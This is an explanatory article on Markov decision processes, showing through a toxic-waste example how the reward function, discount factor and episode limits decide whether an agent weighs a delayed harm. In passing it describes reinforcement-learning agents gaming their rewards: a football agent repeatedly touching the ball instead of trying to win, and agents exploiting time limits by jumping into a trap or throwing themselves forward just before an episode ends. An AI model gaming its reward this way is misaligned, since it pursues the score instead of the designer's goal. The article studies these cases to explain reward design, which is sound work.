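# Reward functions, discount factors and the weight of long-term harm in Markov decision processes

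## Markov decision processes, rewards and discounted returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. Economists and control engineers use MDPs for planning. MDPs are also the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards.

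An action can have consequences much later, so the model needs a way to compare outcomes that occur at different times. The reward function scores each step, and the discount factor sets how much later scores count relative to earlier ones. Together they determine which course of action ranks highest, including whether a benefit today outweighs a harm in the distant future.

### The parts of the model

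Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists five components of a Markov decision process, (S, A, p, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) are the chances of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), which deals with processes that never end, also specifies which actions are available in each state and keeps γ strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either by naming a single action or by giving each action a probability.

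A factory has a load of toxic waste and can either dump it or treat it. Dumping it saves money, modeled as a reward of 1 now, but causes harm 1,000 steps later, modeled as a reward of −5. Treating it gives a reward of 0 now and at every later step. Nothing is random, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor γ determines which action has the higher discounted return.

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Bista stresses that this is a requirement on how the modeller describes the state. A robot whose state is its current camera image, without its velocity, violates the assumption because two identical images can precede different movements. The waste example would also violate it if the state recorded only whether the factory yard is empty, since the yard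 is empty after both dumping and treatment, but only dumping leads to later harm. The state therefore has to include whether waste was dumped and how many steps ago, which adds a thousand states to the model. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a modeller can always satisfy the assumption by including the whole past in the state, but the modeller has to realise that the past matters. If the state does not track the dumping, the model cannot represent the later harm as its consequence, whatever the discount factor.

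### Three ways to write a reward

A reward function can assign a reward to a state, R(s), to an action in a state, R(s, a), or to a whole transition, R(s, a, s′). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow all three and exclude only rewards that depend on earlier history. A reward function that does not depend on that history is also called "Markov".

The transition form looks the richest, yet it reduces to R(s, a). Multiply the reward for each possible next state by the probability of that state, and add up over all s′:

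R(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

In Bista's grid world, a robot gets 10 for reaching its charger, −5 for hitting a wall and −1 for an ordinary step. The command "right" moves it right with probability 0.8, up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.1. Suppose the charger is on its right, a wall above it and open floor below. Then the expected reward is R(s, right) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.4. *A quantum invitation to probability theory* (2020) shows that the same averaging turns a reward on states alone into a reward on actions.

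An MDP ranks policies by their expected total reward, which stays the same when the averages R(s, a) replace the rewards R(s, a, s′), so the two forms rank all policies alike. However, the average of 7.4 does not show the one-in-ten chance of a collision, and it holds only for these slip probabilities. On a more slippery floor, the modeller has to recalculate R(s, a), while R(s, a, s′) stays the same. Ranking by expected total also means that a certain harm of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 10 count as equally bad, unless the designer has already built extra aversion to the larger harm into the numbers.

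### Return and value

The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward k steps from now has weight γᵏ, so the present reward counts in full. If γ = 0, only the present reward counts, and if γ = 1, timing makes no difference. For values in between, later rewards count less. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that reaches it sooner scores higher.

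A policy's return can vary by chance, so an optimal policy is one with the highest average, or expected, return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Every term of the return after r₀ contains a factor γ. Pull that factor out, and what remains is the return counted from the next step: G₀ = r₀ + γG₁. Taking expectations, and choosing the best action at each state, gives the Bellman equation for the optimal value V*:

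V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the action that makes this sum largest. For a fixed policy, the equation averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum.

In one of Bista's exercises, an agent receives rewards of 2, 0 and 5, after which the process ends, and γ is 0.5. The last state is worth 5. The state before it is worth 0 plus half of 5, which is 2.5, and the first state is worth 2 plus half of 2.5, which is 3.25. Adding the discounted rewards from first to last gives the same figure: 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25.

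Suppose we extend the exercise so that the agent can also take a reward of 3 and stop in the first state. The Bellman equation takes the larger of 3 and 3.25, so the longer route is better. Lowering γ to 0.4 without changing the rewards reduces the value of the longer route to 2 + 0.16 × 5 = 2.8, which makes stopping better. The two choices have equal value at about γ = 0.447, where 2 + 5γ² = 3.

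### When the process ends

The number of rewards in the sum depends on the kind of task. In a finite-horizon task, the agent has a known number of steps. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the number of steps can vary; Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot. A continuing task has no natural end; Bista's examples are traffic control and the cooling of data centres. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the same notation for episodic and continuing tasks by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0, so the sum can formally run for ever. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that some processes are neither episodic nor continuing, because the agent can reach the terminal state but can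 also avoid it indefinitely.

For a delayed harm, this choice can matter more than the discount factor. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maximum episode length, which some designers set to keep an agent from getting stuck in uninteresting parts of its environment. If the waste example is capped at 500 steps, the episode ends before the harm occurs. Dumping then has a return of 1 and treatment a return of 0, even without discounting.

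### Why γ below 1 is convenient

In a task with a known last step, γ = 1 causes no trouble, since the sum has finitely many terms. Continuing tasks are harder. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step for ever and another earns 2. Both undiscounted returns are infinite, and comparing the totals cannot show that the policy earning 2 is better. With γ below 1, a constant reward r forms a geometric series:

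r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the two policies are worth 10 and 20. The series also bounds the return for any other stream of rewards. If no reward is larger than M in size, the return is no larger than M / (1 − γ) in size. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that an endless task with γ = 1 has an infinite return. This is true for a constant nonzero reward, but not in general. In the waste example only two rewards differ from 0, so the return is finite at any γ.

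Discounting also makes the Bellman equation solvable by iteration. Value iteration starts with any guess for the values, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the equation and uses the result as the next guess. To see why this works, suppose that two guesses differ by at most d in any state. The update uses the same rewards for both guesses and multiplies the values of the next states, which differ by at most d, by γ. Averaging over next states and taking the best action cannot widen the gap. The updated guesses therefore differ by at most γd, so the update is a contraction.

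If one of the two guesses is the true V*, which the update leaves unchanged, each round shrinks the other guess's error to at most γ times its previous size. Guaranteeing an error below one per cent of the initial error takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics* (2021) uses the same property, with Banach's fixed-point theorem, to show that the Bellman equation for a given policy has exactly one solution.

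At γ = 1, the Bellman equation can fail to determine a state's value, even in a process with only one state. Suppose that state always leads back to itself with reward r. Its Bellman equation is V = r + γV, which gives V = r / (1 − γ) when γ < 1. At γ = 1 the equation becomes V = r + V, which has no solution if r ≠ 0 and holds for every V if r = 0.

These are good mathematical reasons to want γ below 1, but they concern whether the calculation works and don't imply that a later harm matters less.

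### What the reward is for, and whose goal it is

Designers write reward functions both to define a task and to leave "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it, a distinction that Abel and colleagues draw, following earlier work. A reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else defines the task well enough but gives poor guidance. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent that receives no reward signal has nothing to learn from, so it acts at random until it happens upon a nonzero reward. Designers therefore often substitute a more informative reward. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, but some are easier to learn from than others. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby (2022) found that a penalty for every step led to faster learning in small test environments than a reward for reaching the goal.

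Rewards meant to guide learning can conflict with rewards that define the goal. Murphy imagines a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer meant the extra reward as a hint, but the agent maximises a single total that doesn't separate the hint from the goal.

Abel and colleagues distinguish two parties, whom they call Alice and Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function, and perhaps chooses γ as well. Bob is the learning agent that maximises the resulting return. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. They too treat the case where the preferences are the designer's separately from the case where they are the agent's own.

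*RDA* (2026) puts the distance between the two parties into a formula. The designer gives an instruction I, for instance in words. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and produces a policy, L(E, R). A separate score then measures how well the behaviour of that policy fits the instruction, and the design problem is to find the reward function that makes

score( L(E, R), I )

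as large as possible. A policy can thus have the highest possible return and still score badly. The formula searches over reward functions only. The discount factor is not a separate item in it, although a different γ can produce a different policy from the same rewards.

Alice may well think that a harm of 5 is as bad in 1,000 steps as it would be today. Bob's return weights that harm by γ¹⁰⁰⁰, and includes it at all only if Alice put the −5 into the reward function and the countdown into the state. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, "just like the design of the reward function", and says it has to reflect the desired behaviour. On that view, γ is part of how Alice tells Bob what she wants, even if she picked it only to make the sums converge.

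## How much a delayed harm counts

Dumping the waste gives a reward of 1 now and −5 after 1,000 steps, so its return is 1 − 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰. Treating the waste has a return of 0. An agent that maximises its return therefore dumps the waste if 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is less than 1 and treats it if 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is more than 1.

### The break-even rule

The same comparison works for any harm and any delay. If an action gains 1 now and causes a harm of H after n steps, its return is 1 − γⁿH. The gain outweighs the harm when γⁿH < 1 or, dividing both sides by γⁿ, when

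H < γ⁻ⁿ

The break-even harm is γ⁻ⁿ, the size at which the action is as good as doing nothing. If the gain is g instead of 1, the break-even harm is gγ⁻ⁿ. If the harm has probability p, its expected size pH replaces H.

For the waste example, n is 1,000 and H is 5:

| γ | Weight after 1,000 steps | Discounted harm | Return from dumping | Break-even harm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.0000 | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ | Dump |
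| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 23,164 | Dump |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 1.84 | −0.84 | 2.72 | Treat |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 4.52 | −3.52 | 1.11 | Treat |

The best action changes where 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1, which is at γ = 5^(−1/1000), or about 0.9984.

A harm at step 1,000 gets about 8,500 times as much weight when γ is 0.999 as when it is 0.99. Dive into Deep Learning's *Markov Decision Process (MDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a reward at step 1,000 to illustrate how heavily a very small γ discounts the far future, and gives 0.99 as an example of a large γ. But even when γ is 0.99, a reward at step 1,000 has a weight of only 0.00004.

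The break-even harm grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, every additional 229 steps multiply it by ten. A gain of 1 therefore outweighs any finite harm that is delayed long enough.

### A harm that never ends

Some harms continue once they have started. Suppose the dumped waste leaks into a river and causes a harm of h at every step from step n onwards. The discounted harms form a geometric series that starts at γⁿh, so their sum is

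γⁿh / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an endless harm of 1 per step that starts at step 1,000 has a discounted total of about 0.004, so a single immediate gain of 1 outweighs it more than 200 times over. Without discounting, the harm's total would be infinite. With discounting, it adds up to only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 when measured from the step at which it begins, and the delay multiplies that 100 by about 0.00004. The leak would have to cause a harm of about 232 per step, for ever, to stop the agent from dumping.

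At γ = 0.999, the endless harm of 1 per step has a discounted total of 368, and the agent treats the waste. It starts doing so at a γ of about 0.9948, which is lower than the 0.9984 in the original example because the harms add up.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a perpetuity, a constant positive reward that continues forever, by over 10%. For a reward of 1 per step, the value rises from 100 to 111. The effect is much larger when there is a delay. The same change in γ multiplies the weight of a single harm at step 1,000 by 2.7, and the weight of the endless leak by about 3, from 0.004 to 0.013. A designer who chooses between 0.990 and 0.991 because one trains slightly better therefore also changes the weight of a distant harm by a factor of about three.

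### Half-life and effective horizon

The half-life of a discount factor is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has fallen to one half. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) introduces the term for the speed at which past outcomes lose influence, and the same definition works for future ones. Setting γᵗ = 1/2 and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

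For the four discount factors in the table, the half-lives are about 7, 69, 693 and 6,931 steps.

A more common measure is the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps for the same four values. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a constant reward that continues forever has the same discounted value as the undiscounted sum of that reward over the effective horizon. The share of the total weight beyond step N is γᴺ, which is about 1/e, or 37%, at the effective horizon. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023), in *UGAE*, use that share to define an effective horizon for other forms of discounting. They also warn that there is usually no clear point beyond which rewards stop mattering.

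The horizon depends on how much of the total weight one is prepared to ignore. *AIXIjs* (2017) uses the ε-effective horizon, the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total weight remains. For a constant γ, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this horizon as the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 299 steps if one ignores 5% of the weight, 459 steps for 1% and 688 steps for 0.1%.

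Even when ε is very small, a harm beyond the horizon can still affect the decision, because its size matters as well as its weight. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that γ = 0.99 effectively disregards everything after step 1,000. That is fair if the later rewards are about as large as the earlier ones, since they then have only 0.004% of the total weight. But a harm of 30,000 at step 1,000 would still be about 1.3 after discounting, enough for the agent to treat the waste. In the original example, the agent starts to treat the waste at γ = 0.9984, even though the effective horizon is then only 622 steps and the harm comes well after it.

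With a higher γ, the harm must be delayed longer before the agent chooses to dump, but a long enough delay still leads it to do so. With a harm of 5, the agent dumps once the delay exceeds about 160 steps at γ = 0.99, 1,609 at 0.999 and 16,094 at 0.9999. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the more general point that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### How long is a step?

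All these numbers count steps, so converting them to seconds or years requires the modeller to decide how long a step lasts. At one step per second, γ = 0.9999 has a half-life of about 1.9 hours, and a harm one day away has a weight of 0.0002. At one step per day, the same γ has a half-life of 19 years. If a step lasts one second, the delay in the waste example is 17 minutes. If a step lasts one year, the delay is a thousand years.

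Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, therefore distinguish algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time. To keep the same discounting in physical time, a modeller who changes the length of a step also has to change γ:

new γ = (old γ)^(new step length / old step length)

Suppose the modeller of the waste example uses γ = 0.999, with which the agent treats the waste, and then divides every step into ten. The harm is now 10,000 steps away. If γ stays at 0.999, the harm weighs only 0.0002 and the agent dumps the waste, although the factory has not changed. Converting γ to the shorter step gives 0.999^0.1, or about 0.9999, and the harm again weighs 1.84. Tallec and colleagues describe how an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted as the steps get shorter.

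A reward that accumulates over time also needs converting. If the leak does a harm of 1 in each old step, it does 0.1 in each new step. The one-off gain from dumping and the one-off harm stay the same.

Pitis compares the effect of step length to interest, where an annual rate is larger than a monthly one. Converting between step lengths can make a discount factor look surprisingly high or low. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) use a γ of 0.5 per second for a robot that takes a step every 30 milliseconds. This is about 0.98 per step, although 0.5 seems extremely short-sighted next to the usual 0.99. In another experiment, they use 0.25 per second, which is about 0.95 per step of 40 milliseconds.

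When steps vary in length, the number of steps is a poor measure of delay, so De Asis and Sutton discount by elapsed time. They also discount the first reward for the time the first step takes, whereas the usual return gives that reward full weight. If all steps are equally long, this extra discount multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If they are not, it can change the ranking. De Asis and Sutton tested both versions on a simulated robot joint that had to reach a target, with irregular steps and an occasional delay of about a second. When both were properly tuned, discounting the first reward never did worse than giving it full weight and sometimes did significantly better.

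A published discount factor is only informative if the step length is also known. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, used a γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, chosen to favour later rewards such as winning the game over short-term gains. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the game runs at 30 frames per second and that the system acts on every fourth frame, so a step lasts 0.13 seconds and the effective horizon of 6,300 steps is 14 minutes. A 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps, so at its start a reward for winning has only about 4% of its undiscounted weight. If each step were a day, the same γ would give an effective horizon of 17 years.

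*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls 1 / (1 − γ) an arbitrary time scale and adds that every way of damping later rewards introduces one. Whoever sets γ and the step length also sets how many minutes or years that time scale lasts, even if they only considered the number of steps.

### The end of the episode

Discounting reduces the weight of a harm gradually as the delay grows, but the end of an episode cuts it to zero at once. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an objective that adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps without a discount factor. It lists as one advantage that this avoids "discounting bias", the systematic favoring of short-term rewards over long-term ones. That holds within the episode, where every reward has a weight of 1, but a reward one step after the end has a weight of 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement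 Learning* treats a fixed horizon as a discount function whose weights drop to zero after the last step.

According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the default time limit in two widely used sets of simulated walking and running tasks is 1,000 steps. With that limit, only steps 0 to 999 would count, so the harm in the waste example would fall just outside the episode.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of what an agent can learn when episodes have a time limit. The agent starts in a state where it can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, for a reward of 1. It can never leave the trap, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent receives any negative reward.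 If the episode never ended, jumping would have a return of 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is positive only for γ below 0.5. For γ between 0.5 and 1, the best policy would be never to jump.

They saw something similar in a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for moving forward. When the robot had 300 steps and could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

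In the waste example, a fixed end can make the decision depend on the date. Suppose an episode lasts 1,200 steps, γ is 1, and the factory can dump its waste at any step, with the harm occurring 1,000 steps later. Dumping in the first 200 steps has a return of −4. Dumping in the last 1,000 steps has a return of 1 because the episode ends before the harm occurs, so the agent waits and then dumps. In an endless process with a constant γ, the decision doesn't change with the date, because the delay between dumping and harm is always the same and the harm is always counted.

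A final reward can account for what happens after an episode ends. With γ = 1, the designer can give a reward of −5 at the end of any episode that leaves a harm still to come, so the return from dumping is again −4. If γ is below 1 and the episode ends at step 500, the final reward has to be −5γ⁵⁰⁰. Discounting it over the first 500 steps gives −5γ¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as in an episode long enough to include the harm.

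Often the task itself has no end, and the time limit only restarts the simulation so that the agent sees more varied situations. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues have the learning algorithm replace the rewards cut off by the time limit with its own estimate of the last state's value, a step known as bootstrapping. They trained the one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* also recommends the method, but notes that researchers often overlook the handling of time limits or fail to document it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice to bootstrap at a time limit but not at a true terminal state.

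Bootstrapping accounts for the delayed harm only if the value estimate for the last state includes it. If every training episode starts with the decision to dump or treat and stops 500 steps later, the agent never receives the −5 and has no data from which to learn that estimate correctly. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states, which here would mean starting some episodes with the waste already in the ground for more than 500 steps. The designer also decides whether an episode's end is treated as a time limit or a true end. If the designer marks the closure of the factory as a terminal state, the algorithm assigns a value of 0 to everything afterwards, even though the waste is still there.

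### Discounted, cut off or never scored

An agent that dumps the waste may be discounting the harm, or the episode may end before the harm occurs. The designer may also have left the harm out of the reward function altogether. Its behaviour is the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ:

| Why the harm has little or no weight | Contribution to the return | Effect of raising γ | Effect of a longer episode |
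|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, with γ = 0.99 | −0.0002 | The harm gains weight | None, if the episode already includes the harm |
| The episode ends at step 500, with γ = 1 | 0 | None, as γ is already 1 | The harm counts in full once the episode includes it |
| The reward function omits the harm | 0 | None | None |

When discounting is the only reason a delayed harm counts for less, the harm is still part of the calculation, and a large enough one still changes the decision. A designer could enlarge the −5 to offset the discount. But if the episode is cut off before the harm occurs, and no final reward or bootstrapped value accounts for it, its size makes no difference, so a harm of a billion at step 1,000 has the same effect on a 500-step episode as no harm.

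The causes can also occur together, and then removing one may not change the agent's behavior. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps, raising γ to 0.9999 leaves the harm outside the episode. Extending the episode to 2,000 steps without changing γ includes the harm, but discounting shrinks it from 5 to 0.0002. In both cases the agent still dumps. It treats the waste only if the designer makes both changes and the reward function contains the −5.

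## What the reward function and the discount factor fix together

In the waste example, under the same rewards, the factory dumps its waste at γ = 0.99 and treats it at γ = 0.999. A large enough penalty makes it treat the waste at γ = 0.99 too. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires both the rewards and the discount factor. Someone who sees only that the factory treats its waste cannot tell whether γ is 0.999 and the penalty is 5, or γ is 0.99 and the penalty is 30,000.

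An agent's values, meaning how it ranks policies, depend on both the reward function and the discount factor. Some changes to the rewards leave this ranking unchanged, so they cannot give a distant harm more weight.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Rewards of 100 and −500 therefore describe the same waste problem as 1 and −5. The size of a penalty matters only relative to the other rewards. Scaling up every reward does not give a heavily discounted harm more relative weight, because the gain from dumping grows in proportion.

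Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless process doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy. It can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, because longer episodes include the constant more times. In the earlier exercise at γ = 0.4, stopping at once for a reward of 3 beats the longer route, whose rewards of 2, 0 and 5 are worth 2.8. If the designer adds 1 to each reward, stopping is worth 4 and the longer route is worth 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 6 = 4.36, so the agent carries on. Subtracting a constant can make an agent end the episode early.

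### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent usually gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals, so that the agent gets hints along the way.

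To see why the hints do not change the goal, add them up along one course of events, with the usual discount weights:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and later terms cancel in the same way. After N steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. In an endless process with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last term goes to zero. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states this result as a lemma. Because the change is the same for every policy, the whole ranking stays the same, including the order of the bad policies.

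Murphy's football agent, which learned to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win, shows the difference this makes. Let the potential be 1 while the agent has the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Gaining the ball then adds 0.99 to the reward, each further step with it subtracts 0.01, and losing it subtracts 1. The agent can no longer benefit from losing and regaining the ball. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that single steps around a loop can still carry a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

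A constant shift in reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. If Φ equals k in every state, each step adds γk − k, or −(1 − γ)k. Such a shift can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length, because an episode that ends after N steps has a leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) = γᴺk, which depends on N. Designers therefore set the potential to zero in terminal states, which rules out a nonzero constant. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this condition for episodic tasks.

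Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, there are transition probabilities and original rewards for which, as *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem, no optimal policy of the altered problem is optimal in the original one. That is a warning to designers who do not know the environment. Someone who does know it has more freedom, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much. For given transition probabilities and a given γ, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if one can turn the first into the second by three operations:

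- positive scaling;
- potential-based shaping;
- moving reward between the possible next states without changing the average R(s, a).

Bista's robot is an example of the last of these. Its average reward for moving right stays at 7.4 if the reward for hitting the wall changes from -5 to -15 and the reward for reaching open floor changes from -1 to 9.

More changes are safe if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. For example, at γ = 0.999 the agent already treats the waste, so raising the penalty from 5 to 5 million does not change its choice.

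### Why shaping leaves a distant harm distant

Using a potential to penalize dumping the waste immediately does not necessarily deter a short-sighted agent. Suppose the potential Φ is −5 in every state where the waste is in the ground and the harm is still to come, and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.99, dumping now brings the gain of 1 plus a shaping term of 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95, for an immediate total of −3.95.

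But later additions to the reward cancel this penalty. Each of the 999 waiting steps adds 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05, and the step when the harm occurs adds 5 as the potential returns to 0. Discounted to the moment of the decision, these additions total exactly 4.95. The return from dumping is still 0.9998, so an agent that maximises return still dumps.

No other potential does better, since each one shifts the returns from dumping and treating equally. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial value estimates. Shaping therefore acts like a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience.

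Researchers have looked for ways around the restriction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any reward function into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. In the waste problem, the designer wants such a change, but the addition is then a new decision about what the agent should value rather than a neutral hint, and it needs to be justified as such.

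### A reward for the short-sighted agent

Pitis proved that a suitable reward always exists, under conditions that the waste example meets. Suppose a utility U describes how good each way of behaving really is. It need not involve discounting. U*(s) is the utility of acting as well as possible from state s, and U*(s, a) the utility of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, the reward

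R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

makes the truly best policy optimal for an agent with that γ. Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP".

We can prove this by substituting U* for the optimal value in the Bellman equation. The bracket becomes R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], which equals U*(s, a) by construction, and its maximum over all actions is U*(s). So U* solves the equation, and with γ below 1 the equation has only one solution. The agent's values therefore equal the true ones, and the same actions are optimal. For each γ, only one reward function makes all these values match, although many others would make the same policy optimal.

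Now suppose the true utility is an undiscounted total of rewards r(s, a), so that U*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[U*(s′)]. Substituting this into Pitis's formula gives

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − γ)E[U*(s′)]

At every step, an agent with discount factor γ leaves out a share 1 − γ of the future's value. The correction adds that share to the current reward, so the total value is the same as it would be without discounting.

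In the waste example, U* is −5 from the moment after dumping until the harm occurs, and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the reward for dumping becomes 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.95. Each waiting step costs 0.05, and the harm itself still costs 5. The return is −4, which is what dumping is worth without discounting. Other discount factors give the same total by different routes:

| γ | Reward for dumping | Reward per waiting step | Waiting steps, discounted total | Harm, discounted | Return from dumping |
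|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −4.95 | −0.0002 | −4 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | −0.005 | −3.16 | −1.84 | −4 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | −0.0005 | −0.48 | −4.52 | −4 |

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, so deterring dumping requires an immediate penalty of 4. At γ = 0.99 nearly all the deterrence comes from the small penalties during the wait, which the agent never gets back, as it does the shaping penalty.

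Shaping Pitis's reward with Φ = U* gives an even simpler reward with the same optimal policy. The new reward is U*(s, a) − U*(s), the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available. Dumping then gets an immediate reward of −4 and every other step gets 0, whatever γ is. Discounting can do no harm here because the designer has included all of an action's consequences in its immediate reward.

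But the designer has to work out those consequences. U*(s′) includes the −5 a thousand steps before the harm occurs, so to calculate it the designer must know that the waste will leak, how likely and how bad the leak is, and what the best response would be. One might have wanted the agent to do this long-range planning. If the designer overlooks the leak, U* after dumping is 0, the correction is also 0, and the agent dumps. A designer who doubts whether the corrections are right has a reason to prefer a high γ. At γ = 0.9999, the agent treats the waste even without the corrections, as long as the reward function includes the −5.

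The formula also needs a finite utility. If the waste leaks for ever and the designer does not discount, the total harm is infinite and the formula cannot be used. The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. Pitis's Cliff Example shows that the ranking of other policies may still be wrong, which matters for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

### Enlarging the penalty

A simpler repair is to leave γ at 0.99 and raise the penalty above the break-even harm of 23,164, about 4,600 times the original 5. This works for this one decision, and the designer needs to know only the delay and the size of the gain to set the penalty.

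A penalty enlarged to offset discounting at one delay is wrong at other delays. Suppose the factory can also run a process that gains 1,000 and causes the same harm of 5 after ten steps. Without discounting, the process is worth 995. But the agent now counts the harm as about 20,900, so it refuses, as it would for any profit below that amount. If the harm takes 2,000 steps instead, the enlarged penalty is discounted to about 0.00004, and the agent dumps again.

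Attaching the large penalty only to harms that arrive 1,000 steps after the dumping corrects the decision to dump but distorts later decisions. Suppose the waste has been in the ground for 900 steps, and the factory can remove it at a cost of 100. Removal isn't worthwhile, because it would prevent a harm of only 5. But the penalty is now only 100 steps away and has a discounted value of about 8,500, so the agent removes the waste. Pitis's reward avoids this mistake because it matches the true utility in every state, not just at the start.

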